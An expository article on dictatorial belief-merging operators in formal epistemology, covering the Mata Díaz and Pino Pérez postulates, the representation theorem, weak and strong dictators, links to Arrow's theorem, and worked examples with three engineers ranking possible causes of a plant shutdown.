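# Dictatorial belief-merging operators

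## How a group's beliefs are merged

A belief-merging operator is a rule that combines the beliefs of several agents into one set of beliefs for the group. The agents may be people, databases, sensors or expert reports. Even when they contradict one another, the operator must return a consistent result that conforms to any outside information the group treats as settled. An operator is dictatorial when one fixed agent's beliefs follow from the result no matter what the others believe. A counterpart of Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting shows that any operator meeting a few conditions that look harmless must be dictatorial, which seems to defeat the purpose of consulting several sources.

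Belief merging grew out of belief revision, the study of how a single agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives. Revision gives the new information precedence over the old. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, reserve the word merging for cases where no source strictly outranks another. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, give an example with three agents. The first believes a and believes that b implies c. The second believes a and b, and the third believes that a is false. Pooling these beliefs produces a contradiction, but the agents disagree only about a. An operator can therefore keep both b and "b implies c", so the group believes c, which none of the three could have inferred alone. Some operators also accept a because the majority believes it, but merging does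 not require this.

### Worlds, belief bases and rankings

Suppose a plant has shut down and three engineers, Ana, Ben and Carla, disagree about the cause. Their disagreement involves two atomic sentences, p (the pump failed) and q (the valve stuck). A possible world, also called an interpretation, is an assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence. Two atomic sentences give four worlds, written 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit is the truth value of p and the second is that of q. In world 10, the pump failed and the valve did not stick.

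A belief base is a formula stating what an agent believes. Its models are the worlds in which the formula is true, which are the worlds the agent considers possible. Ana and Ben both believe p ∧ ¬q (the pump failed and the valve did not stick), so each has the single model 10. Carla believes q and has no opinion about the pump, so her models are 11 and 01.

Each belief base has an underlying ranking of all four worlds by plausibility. This ranking is a total preorder, meaning it compares any two worlds, is transitive, and allows ties. Let w > v mean that w is more plausible than v. The agent's beliefs correspond to the top-ranked worlds.

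| Agent | Ranking of worlds | Belief base |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (agent 1) | 10 > 11 > 00 > 01 | p ∧ ¬q |
| Ben (agent 2) | 10 > 01 > 11 = 00 | p ∧ ¬q |
| Carla (agent 3) | 11 = 01 > 10 = 00 | q |

Ana and Ben have the same belief base but different rankings. This matters when something surprises them. Suppose an inspection shows that the valve did stick, which rules out world 10. Ana falls back on 11 and still thinks the pump failed, while Ben falls back on 01 and now thinks the pump was fine. The formula p ∧ ¬q is the same for both, so it doesn't capture this difference. Hahn, Kern-Isberner and colleagues note in *Merging Marginalized Total Preorders* that a ranking encodes conditional beliefs (what the agent would believe if a given condition held) as well as plain ones. Four worlds admit 15 consistent belief bases, up to logical equivalence, but 75 rankings. Thirteen of those rankings,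 including Ana's and Ben's, have 10 alone at the top and so give the same belief base.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, merge epistemic states instead of formulas. An epistemic state is a belief base plus further information, typically a ranking. Their definition allows any set of objects to serve as epistemic states, together with a function B that gives each object E a consistent belief base B(E). The only further condition is that every consistent formula is logically equivalent to the belief base of some state. Rankings fit this definition, as do Wolfgang Spohn's ordinal conditional functions, which assign each world a number measuring how surprising it would be.

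### Constraints and profiles

A constraint is information that the merged beliefs must entail, whatever the agents believe. If the plant's log proves that at least one of the two parts was at fault, the constraint is p ∨ q, and it rules out world 00. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez treat the constraint as one more epistemic state, mainly so that every input to the operator is of the same kind. Only the belief base of that state affects the merged beliefs.

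The remaining input is the profile, which collects the agents' epistemic states. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's framework, on which most later work builds, represents a profile as a multiset of belief bases, which can contain the same base several times but has no order and no names. For the three engineers, the multiset contains p ∧ ¬q twice and q once, but it does not show that Carla is the one who believes q. The names are unnecessary for treating all sources alike, but a dictator cannot be described without them. A dictator is a particular agent whose beliefs prevail across profiles, so checking for one requires identifying that agent's beliefs in each profile.

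Listing the belief bases in a fixed order does not by itself solve this problem. Several later papers write profiles as lists but treat two lists as equivalent when one is a reordering of the other. They also require equivalent profiles to yield equivalent results, so the result still cannot depend on which agent holds which beliefs. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez instead define a profile as a function that assigns one epistemic state to each named agent of a finite society. The agents have a fixed order, like the natural numbers, and two profiles are equivalent when they contain the same states in the same order. Giving Carla the number 7 instead of 3 produces an equivalent profile, because she still comes last. Swapping her state with Ana's creates a different profile, for which an operator may give a different result.

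### Four postulates and the group ranking

Here Φ is a profile, E is a constraint, and ∇(Φ, E) is the epistemic state that the operator returns. The merged belief base is B(∇(Φ, E)). The symbol ⊢ means "entails", and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to". Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez regard four postulates as the minimum for a rational operator. An operator that satisfies all four is a basic operator.

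- ESF1: B(∇(Φ, E)) ⊢ B(E). The merged beliefs entail the constraint.
- ESF2: if Φ ≡ Φ′ and B(E) ≡ B(E′), then B(∇(Φ, E)) ≡ B(∇(Φ′, E′)). Equivalent profiles under equivalent constraints give equivalent results, so the wording of a constraint makes no difference.
- ESF3: if B(E) ≡ B(E′) ∧ B(E″), then B(∇(Φ, E′)) ∧ B(E″) ⊢ B(∇(Φ, E)). When the constraint E′ tightens to E, every world that was selected before and is still allowed stays selected.
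- ESF4: if, in addition, B(∇(Φ, E′)) ∧ B(E″) is consistent, then B(∇(Φ, E)) ⊢ B(∇(Φ, E′)) ∧ B(E″). As long as at least one selected world survives the tightening, no new world joins the selection.

ESF3 and ESF4 together express the familiar idea that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, lamb and pasta should not switch to lamb because pasta is no longer available. If tightening the constraint eliminates every selected world, the two postulates do not restrict the new selection.

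These modest requirements are equivalent to something much more definite. According to the representation theorem of Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez, an operator satisfies ESF1 to ESF4 exactly when each profile Φ has a ranking of worlds ≥Φ, the same for equivalent profiles, such that for every constraint E

models of B(∇(Φ, E)) = top worlds, under ≥Φ, among the models of B(E).

This ranking is the group ranking. Under a basic operator, the group behaves like a single agent that has its own plausibility ranking and believes whatever holds in the most plausible worlds that satisfy the constraint.

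The proof defines the group ranking using constraints with only two models. For worlds w and v, w ≥Φ v holds when w is a model of the merged beliefs under a constraint whose only models are w and v. Such a constraint always exists because every consistent formula is the belief base of some epistemic state, and by ESF2 the choice of state does not matter. Since the merged beliefs are consistent and entail the constraint, at least one of the two worlds is a model of the merged beliefs. Any two worlds are therefore comparable.

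To show that ≥Φ is transitive, suppose w ≥Φ v and v ≥Φ u, and let T be the set of worlds selected when the constraint allows exactly w, v and u. By ESF3 and ESF4, if T contains a member of a pair of these worlds, then the worlds selected from that pair alone are exactly its members in T. So if u is in T, then v is too, because v is selected from {v, u}. Likewise, if v is in T, then w is too, because w is selected from {w, v}. Since T is not empty, it must contain w. Applying the same rule to {w, u} gives w ≥Φ u.

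The worlds selected under a larger constraint E are also exactly the top worlds in the ranking. If w is selected under E and v is any other world that E allows, then w is also selected from the pair of w and v, so w ≥Φ v, and w is a top world. Conversely, if w is a top world and v is a selected one, then w is selected from the pair, so by the rule w is also selected under E. The ranking is unique because any ranking that satisfies the equation must agree with the operator on every pair. In the other direction, choosing top worlds from a fixed ranking satisfies all four postulates.

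The theorem settles only the group's beliefs. The operator returns a whole epistemic state, and two operators may agree on every merged belief base but return states that rank the less plausible worlds differently. The two-world construction also works for operators that give some sources more weight than others, whereas standard merging assumes that all sources matter equally. Everaere, Fellah and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases*.

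### Agreement and the joining of groups

ESF1 to ESF4 hardly connect the result to what the agents believe. An operator that used the same group ranking for every profile would satisfy them. The next four postulates add this connection. A basic operator that also satisfies them is a fusion operator. Below, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the parts of Φ for two subgroups that split the society, and Eᵢ is the state of agent i.

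- ESF5: if Eⱼ ≠ Eₖ, then B(∇(Eⱼ, E)) and B(∇(Eₖ, E)) fail to be equivalent for some constraint E. A difference between two agents' states should make a difference to belief somewhere, as the difference between Ana and Ben does under the constraint q.
- ESF6: if the conjunction of B(E) with all the B(Eᵢ) is consistent, then B(∇(Φ, E)) is equivalent to that conjunction. Where there is no conflict there is nothing to resolve, and the group should simply pool what its members believe.
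- ESF7: B(∇(Φ₁, E)) ∧ B(∇(Φ₂, E)) ⊢ B(∇(Φ, E)). A world that both subgroups select should remain selected when they join.
- ESF8: if B(∇(Φ₁, E)) ∧ B(∇(Φ₂, E)) is consistent, then B(∇(Φ, E)) ⊢ B(∇(Φ₁, E)) ∧ B(∇(Φ₂, E)). If the subgroups have common ground, the whole group should not stray outside it.
- ESF8W, a weaker substitute for ESF8: under the same condition, B(∇(Φ, E)) ⊢ B(∇(Φ₁, E)) ∨ B(∇(Φ₂, E)). The joined group may select a world that only one subgroup selected, but none that both passed over.

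Each postulate corresponds exactly to a condition on the group ranking. ESF6 means that if there are worlds every agent considers possible, exactly those worlds rank highest. ESF7 means that if both subgroups rank w at least as high as v, so does the whole group. Under ESF8, if one subgroup strictly prefers w to v and the other ranks w at least as high as v, the whole group strictly prefers w. ESF8W guarantees this only when both subgroups strictly prefer w. ESF8W is useful because it allows operators that judge a world by its greatest distance from any agent's beliefs. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that these operators satisfy it but not ESF8.

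No basic operator on the full set of Spohn's numerical functions can satisfy ESF5. There are infinitely many of these functions but only 75 rankings of four worlds, so many different functions must share a group ranking. Basic operators do not have to satisfy ESF5, however, and the representation theorem also holds for Spohn's functions.

Most of these postulates appear in the older literature under the names IC0 to IC8, where IC stands for integrity constraints. ESF1 comes from IC0, ESF2 from IC3, ESF3 and ESF4 from IC7 and IC8, ESF6 from IC2, and ESF7 and ESF8 from IC5 and IC6. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez trace ESF1 to IC1, but in the original list IC1 requires that a consistent constraint yield a consistent result. Their framework has no separate postulate for that, because every epistemic state has a consistent belief base by definition. ESF5 is new, and they drop IC4, a fairness condition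 on merging two belief bases.

### The sum operator

The most natural fusion operator is the sum operator, which orders worlds by the total of their plausibility ranks across agents. A world's rank for an agent is the number of levels below it in that agent's ranking, so the worlds at the bottom have rank 0.

| World | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
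| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The group ranking is 10 > 11 > 01 > 00. With no constraint, or with the constraint p ∨ q, the group believes that the pump failed and the valve did not stick (p ∧ ¬q). If the inspection establishes q, only 11 and 01 remain. Since 11 beats 01 by 3 to 2, the group then believes that both parts failed.

The example also shows how subgroups combine. Suppose the constraint excludes only 10. Ana and Ben together score 2 for 11 and 1 each for 01 and 00, so they select 11. Carla alone selects 11 and 01. Only 11 is in both selections, and all three together select exactly 11, as ESF7 and ESF8 require. Under ESF7 and ESF8W, the group would also have been allowed to select both 11 and 01.

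Adding ranks in this way is a form of the Borda count, the voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot. In *Borda, Cancellation and Belief Merging*, Everaere, Fellah and colleagues (2021) note a second definition, which subtracts a candidate's defeats from its victories in head-to-head comparisons. The two definitions agree when no voter has ties but can disagree otherwise. They give the same order for the engineers, whose rankings include ties.

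Their paper, like most of the literature, uses the opposite ranking, in which lower is better and the merged beliefs correspond to the minimal worlds the constraint allows. Reversing the ranking doesn't change the result for sums. Counting levels down from the top instead of up from the bottom gives the four worlds penalties of 1, 3, 4 and 5, and 10 still has the smallest. The reversal can change the result for the maximum, because a world's greatest penalty comes from the agent who finds it least plausible, while its greatest plausibility rank comes from the agent who finds it most plausible. Merging by greatest plausibility rank violates ESF6, although Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez say it satisfies that postulate. Suppose one agent ranks 11 and 10 together above the other two worlds, and another ranks 11 alone above the other three. The only world both agents rank highest is 11, but 11 and 10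 both have a greatest rank of 1, so the group would leave both open.

Summation assumes that a step in one agent's ranking means as much as a step in another's. In *An Analysis of Sum-Based Incommensurable Belief Base Merging*, Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit study what happens when sources do not share a scale. Ana distinguishes four levels and Carla only two, so Ana can put up to three points between a pair of worlds and Carla at most one. Between 10 and 01, Ana's three points in favour of 10 outweigh Carla's single point against it. But Carla's one step may express a firmer conviction than all three of Ana's. If it counted for more than three points, 11 would overtake 10, and the group would believe that the valve had stuck as well.

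## What makes a merging operator dictatorial

Under the sum operator, Carla's ranking of 11 above 10 is outweighed by Ana's and Ben's rankings. An operator could instead multiply Carla's ranks by seven before adding. With four worlds, no agent can separate two worlds by more than three points, so Ana and Ben together can oppose Carla by at most six. Every strict comparison Carla makes therefore becomes the group's, whatever the other two believe, which makes her a dictator among the three engineers. The totals are now 9 for world 11, 8 for 01, 5 for 10 and 1 for 00, so the group believes that both parts failed, although Ana and Ben both think the valve was fine.

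### The postulate

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez want the group's beliefs not to depend on a single agent. Their postulate ESF-D states the opposite property, which they say good operators should avoid.

- ESF-D: for every finite society N there is a member k such that, for every profile Φ of N and every constraint E, B(∇(Φ, E)) ⊢ B(∇(Eₖ, E)).

Such a member is a dictator in N, and an operator that satisfies ESF-D is dictatorial.

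In the definition, the member k comes before the profile, so it must be possible to name the dictator before learning what anyone believes. But k comes after the society, so different societies may have different dictators, since Carla cannot dictate to a group she does not belong to. In their examples, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez let the highest-numbered member rule, which is agent 3 in a society of agents 1, 2 and 3, but agent 2 if agent 3 leaves.

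ESF2 limits how much the dictator can vary, because under it only the order of the states matters, not the agents' numbers. Under a basic operator, what makes an agent a dictator is therefore more the agent's position in the order than the agent's identity. For example, if the last agent is a dictator in one society of three, the last agent is a dictator in every society of three.

The right-hand side of the entailment, B(∇(Eₖ, E)), is what the operator would return if k were the only source. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez point out that merging a single agent's state amounts to revising it by the constraint. ESF-D therefore compares the group's beliefs with the dictator's beliefs after the dictator has accepted the constraint. If Ana were a dictator and the inspection established that the valve stuck, she could not keep the group from believing it. She would then believe that world 11 is the actual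 world, and the group would have to believe the same.

A dictator's fallback beliefs must prevail, as well as the beliefs the dictator holds when there is no constraint. For example, an operator might place Ana's top worlds first and order the remaining worlds by the sum of all three agents' ranks. Without a constraint, the group then believes everything Ana believes, in every profile. But in the engineers' profile, the group ranking is 10 > 11 > 01 > 00, while Ana ranks 00 above 01. If the inspection shows that the pump was fine, Ana alone would conclude that neither part failed, but the group concludes that the valve stuck, so Ana is not a dictator.

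### Weak and strong dictators

ESF-D requires the merged beliefs to entail the dictator's beliefs, but the two need not be equivalent. If Carla is a dictator, the group may leave both of her models, 11 and 01, open or settle on either one. She can therefore impose her belief about the valve, but not her lack of an opinion about the pump. When Carla's ranks are multiplied by seven, Ana's two points for 11 over 01 outweigh Ben's one point for 01, and the group ends up with a belief about the pump that Carla does not share.

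Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez call this a weak notion of dictator. A strong dictator is an agent whose beliefs under the constraint are always equivalent to the merged beliefs. If Carla were a strong dictator, the group would believe only q.

A strong dictator always leaves only one possible group ranking, while a weak dictator leaves more open the more ties their own ranking contains. As a weak dictator, Carla leaves nine of the 75 possible group rankings open, because 11 and 01 must stay above 10 and 00 but the group can order the worlds within each pair in three ways. Ben has one tie and leaves three rankings open, and Ana has no ties and leaves only one. An agent who found all four worlds equally plausible would leave all 75 open.

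The definition uses the weaker notion because the impossibility theorem holds for weak dictators but not for strong ones. For example, suppose an operator returns a single agent's ranking unchanged but, in larger societies, follows the last agent and breaks that agent's ties by a fixed order of worlds, such as 11, 10, 01, 00. This operator meets all the premises of the theorem. But when Carla, the last agent, believes only that the valve stuck, the group believes that both parts failed, so neither she nor anyone else is a strong dictator. A definition based on equivalence would class the operator as non-dictatorial even though Ana and Ben have no influence on the result. The weaker definition covers both this case and the milder one in which the other agents decide between worlds that the dictator ranks equally.

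### Dictators in the group ranking

ESF-D is stated only in terms of belief bases. But for a basic operator, every profile also has a group ranking, and a dictator is easy to recognise in that ranking. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that the following three statements are equivalent for any basic operator.

1. The operator is dictatorial.
2. Every society has a member k for whom the entailment in ESF-D holds in every profile, under every constraint with at most two models.
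3. Every society has a member k such that, in every profile and for all worlds w and v, if k alone ranks w > v, then the group ranks w > v.

Here "k alone" means the ranking the operator assigns to a profile containing only k's state. For the sum operator, this is k's own ranking.

Statement 1 implies statement 2, because statement 2 covers only some of the constraints. To show that statement 2 implies statement 3, suppose that k alone ranks w > v in some profile Φ. Take a constraint E whose only models are w and v. If k were the only source, the operator would select w and reject v, so w is the only model of B(∇(Eₖ, E)). By statement 2, the merged beliefs of the whole society entail B(∇(Eₖ, E)), so they can have no model except w. Since they are consistent, w is their model, and by the representation theorem the group ranks w > v.

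To prove that statement 3 implies statement 1, suppose that k satisfies statement 3 but the entailment fails under some constraint E. Then the group selects a world v that k alone would not select. By ESF1, E allows v, so k must rank some other allowed world w strictly above v. By statement 3, the group also ranks w strictly above v. But the group selects only its top-ranked allowed worlds, so it could not have selected v.

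A strong dictator is an agent whose ranking is the same as the group's. If the merged beliefs are equivalent to the agent's under every constraint with two models, the two rankings must agree on every pair of models, including ties.

Constraints with two models are enough to test for a dictator because each compares one pair of worlds, and these comparisons determine what the group selects under any larger constraint. Constraints with a single model cannot help identify a dictator, since everyone must accept that one world. With two atomic sentences, there are 15 constraints up to logical equivalence, of which six have two models. With three, there are 255, of which 28 have two models.

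The test quickly clears the sum operator. In the engineers' profile, each agent makes at least one strict comparison that the group reverses.

| Agent | Agent's ranking | Group's ranking | Sums | Constraint that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 00 > 01 | 01 > 00 | 2 to 1 | ¬p |
| Ben | 01 > 11 | 11 > 01 | 3 to 2 | q |
| Carla | 11 > 10 | 10 > 11 | 5 to 3 | p |

If the inspection shows that the pump failed, for instance, only 11 and 10 remain. On her own, Carla would conclude that the valve stuck too, while the group concludes that it did not. This one profile shows that the three engineers have no dictator. ESF-D requires a dictator in every society, so the sum operator is not dictatorial.

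Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez reach the same conclusion from the symmetry of addition. If Carla were a dictator, the group would have to rank 11 above 10 in the engineers' profile. If Carla and Ana then exchanged rankings, the group would have to rank 10 above 11. But the exchange does not change any of the sums, so the group's ranking must stay the same. The same argument shows that no agent can be a dictator in any society of two or more.

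An agent is a dictator only if the agent's strict comparisons prevail in every profile. Three agents who each rank four worlds can produce 75³, or 421,875, profiles. Instead of checking each one, we normally prove dictatorship from the rule itself, as in the example where Carla's ranks were multiplied by seven.

### Influence short of dictatorship

An agent can agree with the group under almost every constraint without being a dictator. Under the sum operator, the group's ranking differs from Ana's only in the order of 01 and 00. Ana and the group therefore reach the same beliefs under 14 of the 15 possible constraints. The exception is ¬p, which leaves only those two worlds. Even agreement under all 15 would not prove that she is a dictator, because it would cover only one profile.

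The economist Aanund Hylland made a similar objection to theories of social choice that consider only a single profile of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his observation that a "dictator" in such a theory may simply be someone who is on the winning side of every issue, in a perfectly democratic process. The entry gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest, on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers one option to another, his neighbour does too, and they form a majority. Zelig is therefore a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only copies his neighbour's preferences.

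The example works because the committee's preferences can combine only in certain ways. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez allow any assignment of epistemic states to agents, so in some profiles Zelig disagrees with both of the others. To be a dictator he would have to prevail in those profiles too, which he could not do under majority vote. Allowing every profile brings the formal definition closer to the ordinary idea of power. If a dictator's comparison of two worlds changes from w > v to v > w while everyone else's state stays the same, the group's comparison must change with it.

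Some agents can prevent the group from holding a belief but cannot make it hold one. For example, a rule might leave open every world that either Ana or Carla would leave open on her own. If the pump is known to have failed, Ana settles on 10 and Carla on 11, so the group leaves both open and has no opinion about the valve. Carla can keep the group from believing that the valve was fine, but she cannot make it believe that the valve stuck. The result is always consistent with her beliefs under the constraint, but for her to be a dictator, those beliefs would have to follow from the result.

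In voting theory, an agent like Carla is called a nominator. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) defines a nominator as a voter who always has at least one favourite among the chosen alternatives. The paper also calls nominators weak dictators, but in a different sense from the one above, because the chosen alternatives may also include those the nominator likes least. *On manipulation in merging epistemic states* (2023) applies the distinction to belief merging, treating dictators and nominators as two kinds of powerful agent.

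The rule that gives Ana and Carla this blocking power is not a basic operator. Without a constraint, it selects 10, 11 and 01. When ¬p rules out 10 and 11, ESF4 requires that only 01 remain, but the rule also selects 00 because Ana alone would choose it. The pairwise comparisons show the same problem. The group ties 11 with 01 and 01 with 00, yet it puts 11 strictly above 00 because Ana and Carla agree on that comparison. No ranking can contain all three comparisons.

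Allan Gibbard showed that this pattern is typical of voting rules whose strict social preferences are transitive but whose ties need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, except the ban on dictators, has a group of oligarchs. Society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers the other. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

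For a basic operator, an agent who holds a veto under every constraint is a dictator. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* defines a vetoer as a voter whose least preferred alternative is never chosen, provided that there is only one such alternative. This can seem like even less power than a nominator has, since in an election with ten candidates it leaves nine who might win. But when the constraint allows only w and v, and the agent ranks w above v, vetoing v leaves w as the only possible result. The group therefore adopts every strict comparison the agent makes, as statement 3 requires. Under the same constraint, a nominator can guarantee only that w is selected, and v may be selected with it.

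A group can also adopt a single agent's view every time without having a dictator, if which agent it follows can vary. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) study rules for combining graphs, which include rankings as a special case. They call a rule a representative-voter rule if its result always matches some agent's input. One natural version picks the agent whose ranking is closest to the others'.

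One way to measure the distance between two of the engineers' rankings is to count two points for every pair of worlds they order oppositely and one point for every pair that only one of them ties. Ana and Ben are then 5 points apart, Ben and Carla 7, and Ana and Carla 8. Ben's ranking has the smallest total distance from the other two, at 12 points against 13 for Ana's and 15 for Carla's, so the group adopts it.

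Now suppose Ana changes her ranking to match Carla's. Their rankings are now 0 points apart and each is 7 points from Ben's, so Ben's total rises to 14. The group adopts Ana and Carla's shared ranking, which places 11 above 10, although Ben places 10 above 11. Either of the others could become the outlier in the same way, so none of the three is a dictator. Under this rule, some agent's view prevails in each profile, but ESF-D requires it to be the same agent in every profile.

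Endriss and Grandi call a rule a dictatorship only if a single agent completely determines the outcome, which corresponds to a strong dictator. Every dictatorship in their sense is a representative-voter rule, but a weak dictatorship need not be. For example, when Carla's ranks count seven times, the group ranking is 11 > 01 > 10 > 00, which none of the engineers holds.

### Arrow's definition

Statement 3 is almost exactly Arrow's definition, with worlds in place of social options and plausibility in place of preference. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow calls a rule dictatorial if there is an individual whose strict preference for x over y always makes society prefer x to y, regardless of how everyone else orders the options. Arrow also reasons from choices between two options to choices among many, for the same reason that if society has an ordering, its choices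 from pairs determine its choice from any larger set.

Like ESF-D, Arrow's definition puts no limit on what happens when the dictator is indifferent. Arrow supposes the dictator will then leave the choice to some or all of the other members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that features of the options, such as how equal a society they would produce, could also decide it. In belief merging, a fixed order of worlds that breaks Carla's ties plays the same role. Arrow also informally describes pure dictatorship as social choice based solely on one person's preferences, which is closer to a strong dictator than his formal definition is.

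One of the two real differences is that Arrow considers a fixed society, while ESF-D covers every finite society. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer had already adapted Arrow's conditions to merging in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, where non-dictatorship requires that no source ever completely dominate. They remark that leaving the number and identity of the agents open has subtle effects on this requirement.

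In a society of one, the only member is a dictator under any operator, because the two sides of the entailment in ESF-D are identical. If a dictator in some society were enough to make an operator dictatorial, every operator would be. ESF-D avoids this by requiring a dictator in every society, but an operator can then fail ESF-D and still give some agents complete control. For example, an operator that follows the higher-numbered member in every society of two and adds up ranks in every larger one is not dictatorial, although any two agents who merge their beliefs will have a dictator. Excluding dictators altogether would require that no society of two or more has one.

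The other difference is that Arrow compares society's ordering with the individual's own, while ESF-D compares the merged beliefs with what the operator would return for that agent alone. Take an operator that ignores its inputs and uses the same group ranking for every profile, including profiles with one agent. Merging any agent's state alone gives the same beliefs as merging everyone's, so ESF-D counts every agent as a dictator, and even a strong one, although nobody has any influence. Arrow calls such a rule imposed, meaning that for some pair of options society can never prefer the second to the first, whatever its members want, and he excludes imposed rules by a separate condition. ESF6 is enough to exclude this merging operator, because it requires a one-agent society to have the same beliefs as its member when there is no constraint.

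## Five dictatorial operators compared

Dictatorial operators must all adopt the dictator's strict comparisons, so they differ only in how they treat the dictator's ties. Carla has two ties, one between 11 and 01 and one between 10 and 00.

In each of the five operators below, the last agent in the society is the dictator. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez define all of them except the lexicographic operator.

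- The projective operator uses the dictator's ranking as it stands, ties included.
- The linearised projective operator breaks the dictator's ties by a fixed order of worlds, here 11 > 10 > 01 > 00, which does not depend on anyone's beliefs.
- The quasi-linearised projective operator does the same in societies of two or more but leaves a lone agent's ranking unchanged. The previous section used it to show why the definition of a dictator needs only entailment.
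- The sum-pseudoprojective operator breaks the dictator's ties by the sum of all the agents' ranks.
- The lexicographic operator breaks the dictator's ties by the ranking of the agent just before, breaks any remaining ties by the agent before that, and so on back to the first agent.

With Carla last, Ben second and Ana first, the operators give these results.

| Operator | Group ranking | Beliefs with no constraint | Beliefs under ¬q |
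|---|---|---|---|
| Projective | 11 = 01 > 10 = 00 | q | ¬q |
| Linearised projective | 11 > 01 > 10 > 00 | p ∧ q | p ∧ ¬q |
| Quasi-linearised projective | 11 > 01 > 10 > 00 | p ∧ q | p ∧ ¬q |
| Sum-pseudoprojective | 11 > 01 > 10 > 00 | p ∧ q | p ∧ ¬q |
| Lexicographic | 01 > 11 > 10 > 00 | ¬p ∧ q | p ∧ ¬q |
| Sum (not dictatorial) | 10 > 11 > 01 > 00 | p ∧ ¬q | p ∧ ¬q |

The sum operator gives the belief that Ana and Ben share, while all five dictatorial results contradict it because Carla believes q. The dictatorial operators give different results for the pump, on which Carla has no opinion. The sum-pseudoprojective operator selects 11 because Ana's margin for 11 over 01 is larger than Ben's for 01. The lexicographic operator ignores the size of these margins and selects 01, which Ben favors.

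Three of the operators produce the same group ranking here but give different results in smaller societies. If Ana leaves, nobody opposes Ben's point for 01, so the sum-pseudoprojective operator switches to 01, while the two operators with a fixed order still select 11. If Ben leaves too, only the linearised operator still selects 11, and the others return Carla's belief, q.

The sum-pseudoprojective operator also generalizes the rule that multiplied Carla's ranks by seven. For three agents and four worlds, the two rules give the same group ranking in every profile. When Carla ties two worlds, multiplying her ranks adds the same amount to both, so the unweighted sum determines their order. With more agents or worlds, the multiplier might need to be larger, but the sum-pseudoprojective operator needs no adjustment.

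When epistemic states are rankings, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez construct the operator's full output by ordering worlds by the constraint's ranking and breaking ties with the group ranking. The output's top worlds are therefore those the group ranks highest among the constraint's top worlds, as the representation theorem requires. The constraint thus takes priority over every agent, including the dictator.

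### Which postulates they satisfy

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez check their four dictatorial operators against the postulates and compare them with two non-dictatorial operators, sum and max. The max operator scores a world by its greatest penalty in any agent's ranking. Penalties are counted in levels down from the top, because the version that counts up from the bottom fails ESF6.

Four of the conditions come from voting theory. Unanimity requires that when all agents have the same epistemic state, the group gets the result any one of them would get alone. Pareto requires the group to rank w above v whenever every agent does. Standard Domain requires that a lone agent be able to rank any three worlds in any way. Independence requires the group's comparison of two worlds to depend only on how each agent ranks those two.

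| Condition | Sum | Max | Projective | Linearised | Quasi-linearised | Sum-pseudoprojective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESF5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ESF6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| ESF7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| ESF8 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ESF8W | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Standard Domain | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Unanimity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
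| Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ESF-D (dictatorial) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The projective operator fails ESF6 when the other agents' beliefs would narrow the dictator's. Suppose Ana and Ben are both certain that only the valve is at fault, so each has the single model 01. Carla, the dictator, leaves 11 and 01 open. Their beliefs are compatible, so ESF6 requires the group to believe that 01 is the actual world. The projective operator still leaves both worlds open, because its result depends only on Carla's beliefs.

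ESF8 fails for the same reason, as the engineers' actual rankings show. If an inspection clears the valve, worlds 10 and 00 remain. Ana and Ben, merged as a pair, select 10, while Carla alone selects both worlds, so only 10 is in both selections. When all three merge their beliefs, the projective operator still selects both worlds, leaving the group with no opinion about a pump that two members think failed and the third has no view on. The operator does satisfy ESF7 and ESF8W, because the whole group's ranking always matches that of the subgroup containing Carla. The group therefore selects every world that both subgroups select and none that both reject.

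The linearised operator fails ESF6 even with a single agent. Carla believes only q, but the fixed order turns this into p ∧ q. The operator fails ESF5 because it treats Carla exactly like an agent who actually ranks the worlds 11 > 01 > 10 > 00. It fails Standard Domain because the fixed order breaks every tie.

This arbitrary rule satisfies both ESF7 and ESF8 because those postulates compare the group's result with what the same operator would give each subgroup, and the operator has already removed the ties from every subgroup's ranking. Suppose the fixed order placed 00 above 10. With the valve cleared, the three engineers would conclude that the pump was fine, although Ana and Ben think it failed and Carla has no opinion. This would not violate ESF8, because the operator would also select 00 for Carla alone, so her result would have no outcome in common with the result for Ana and Ben.

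The quasi-linearised operator keeps a lone agent's ties but uses the fixed order to break ties for a group. Under the constraint q, Ben alone selects 01, and Carla alone selects both 11 and 01. Merged as a pair, they select only 11, because the fixed order prefers it. This drops 01, the one world that both would select individually, and so violates ESF7 and ESF8. Unanimity also fails, because three agents who all share Carla's ranking would each believe q individually but p ∧ q as a group.

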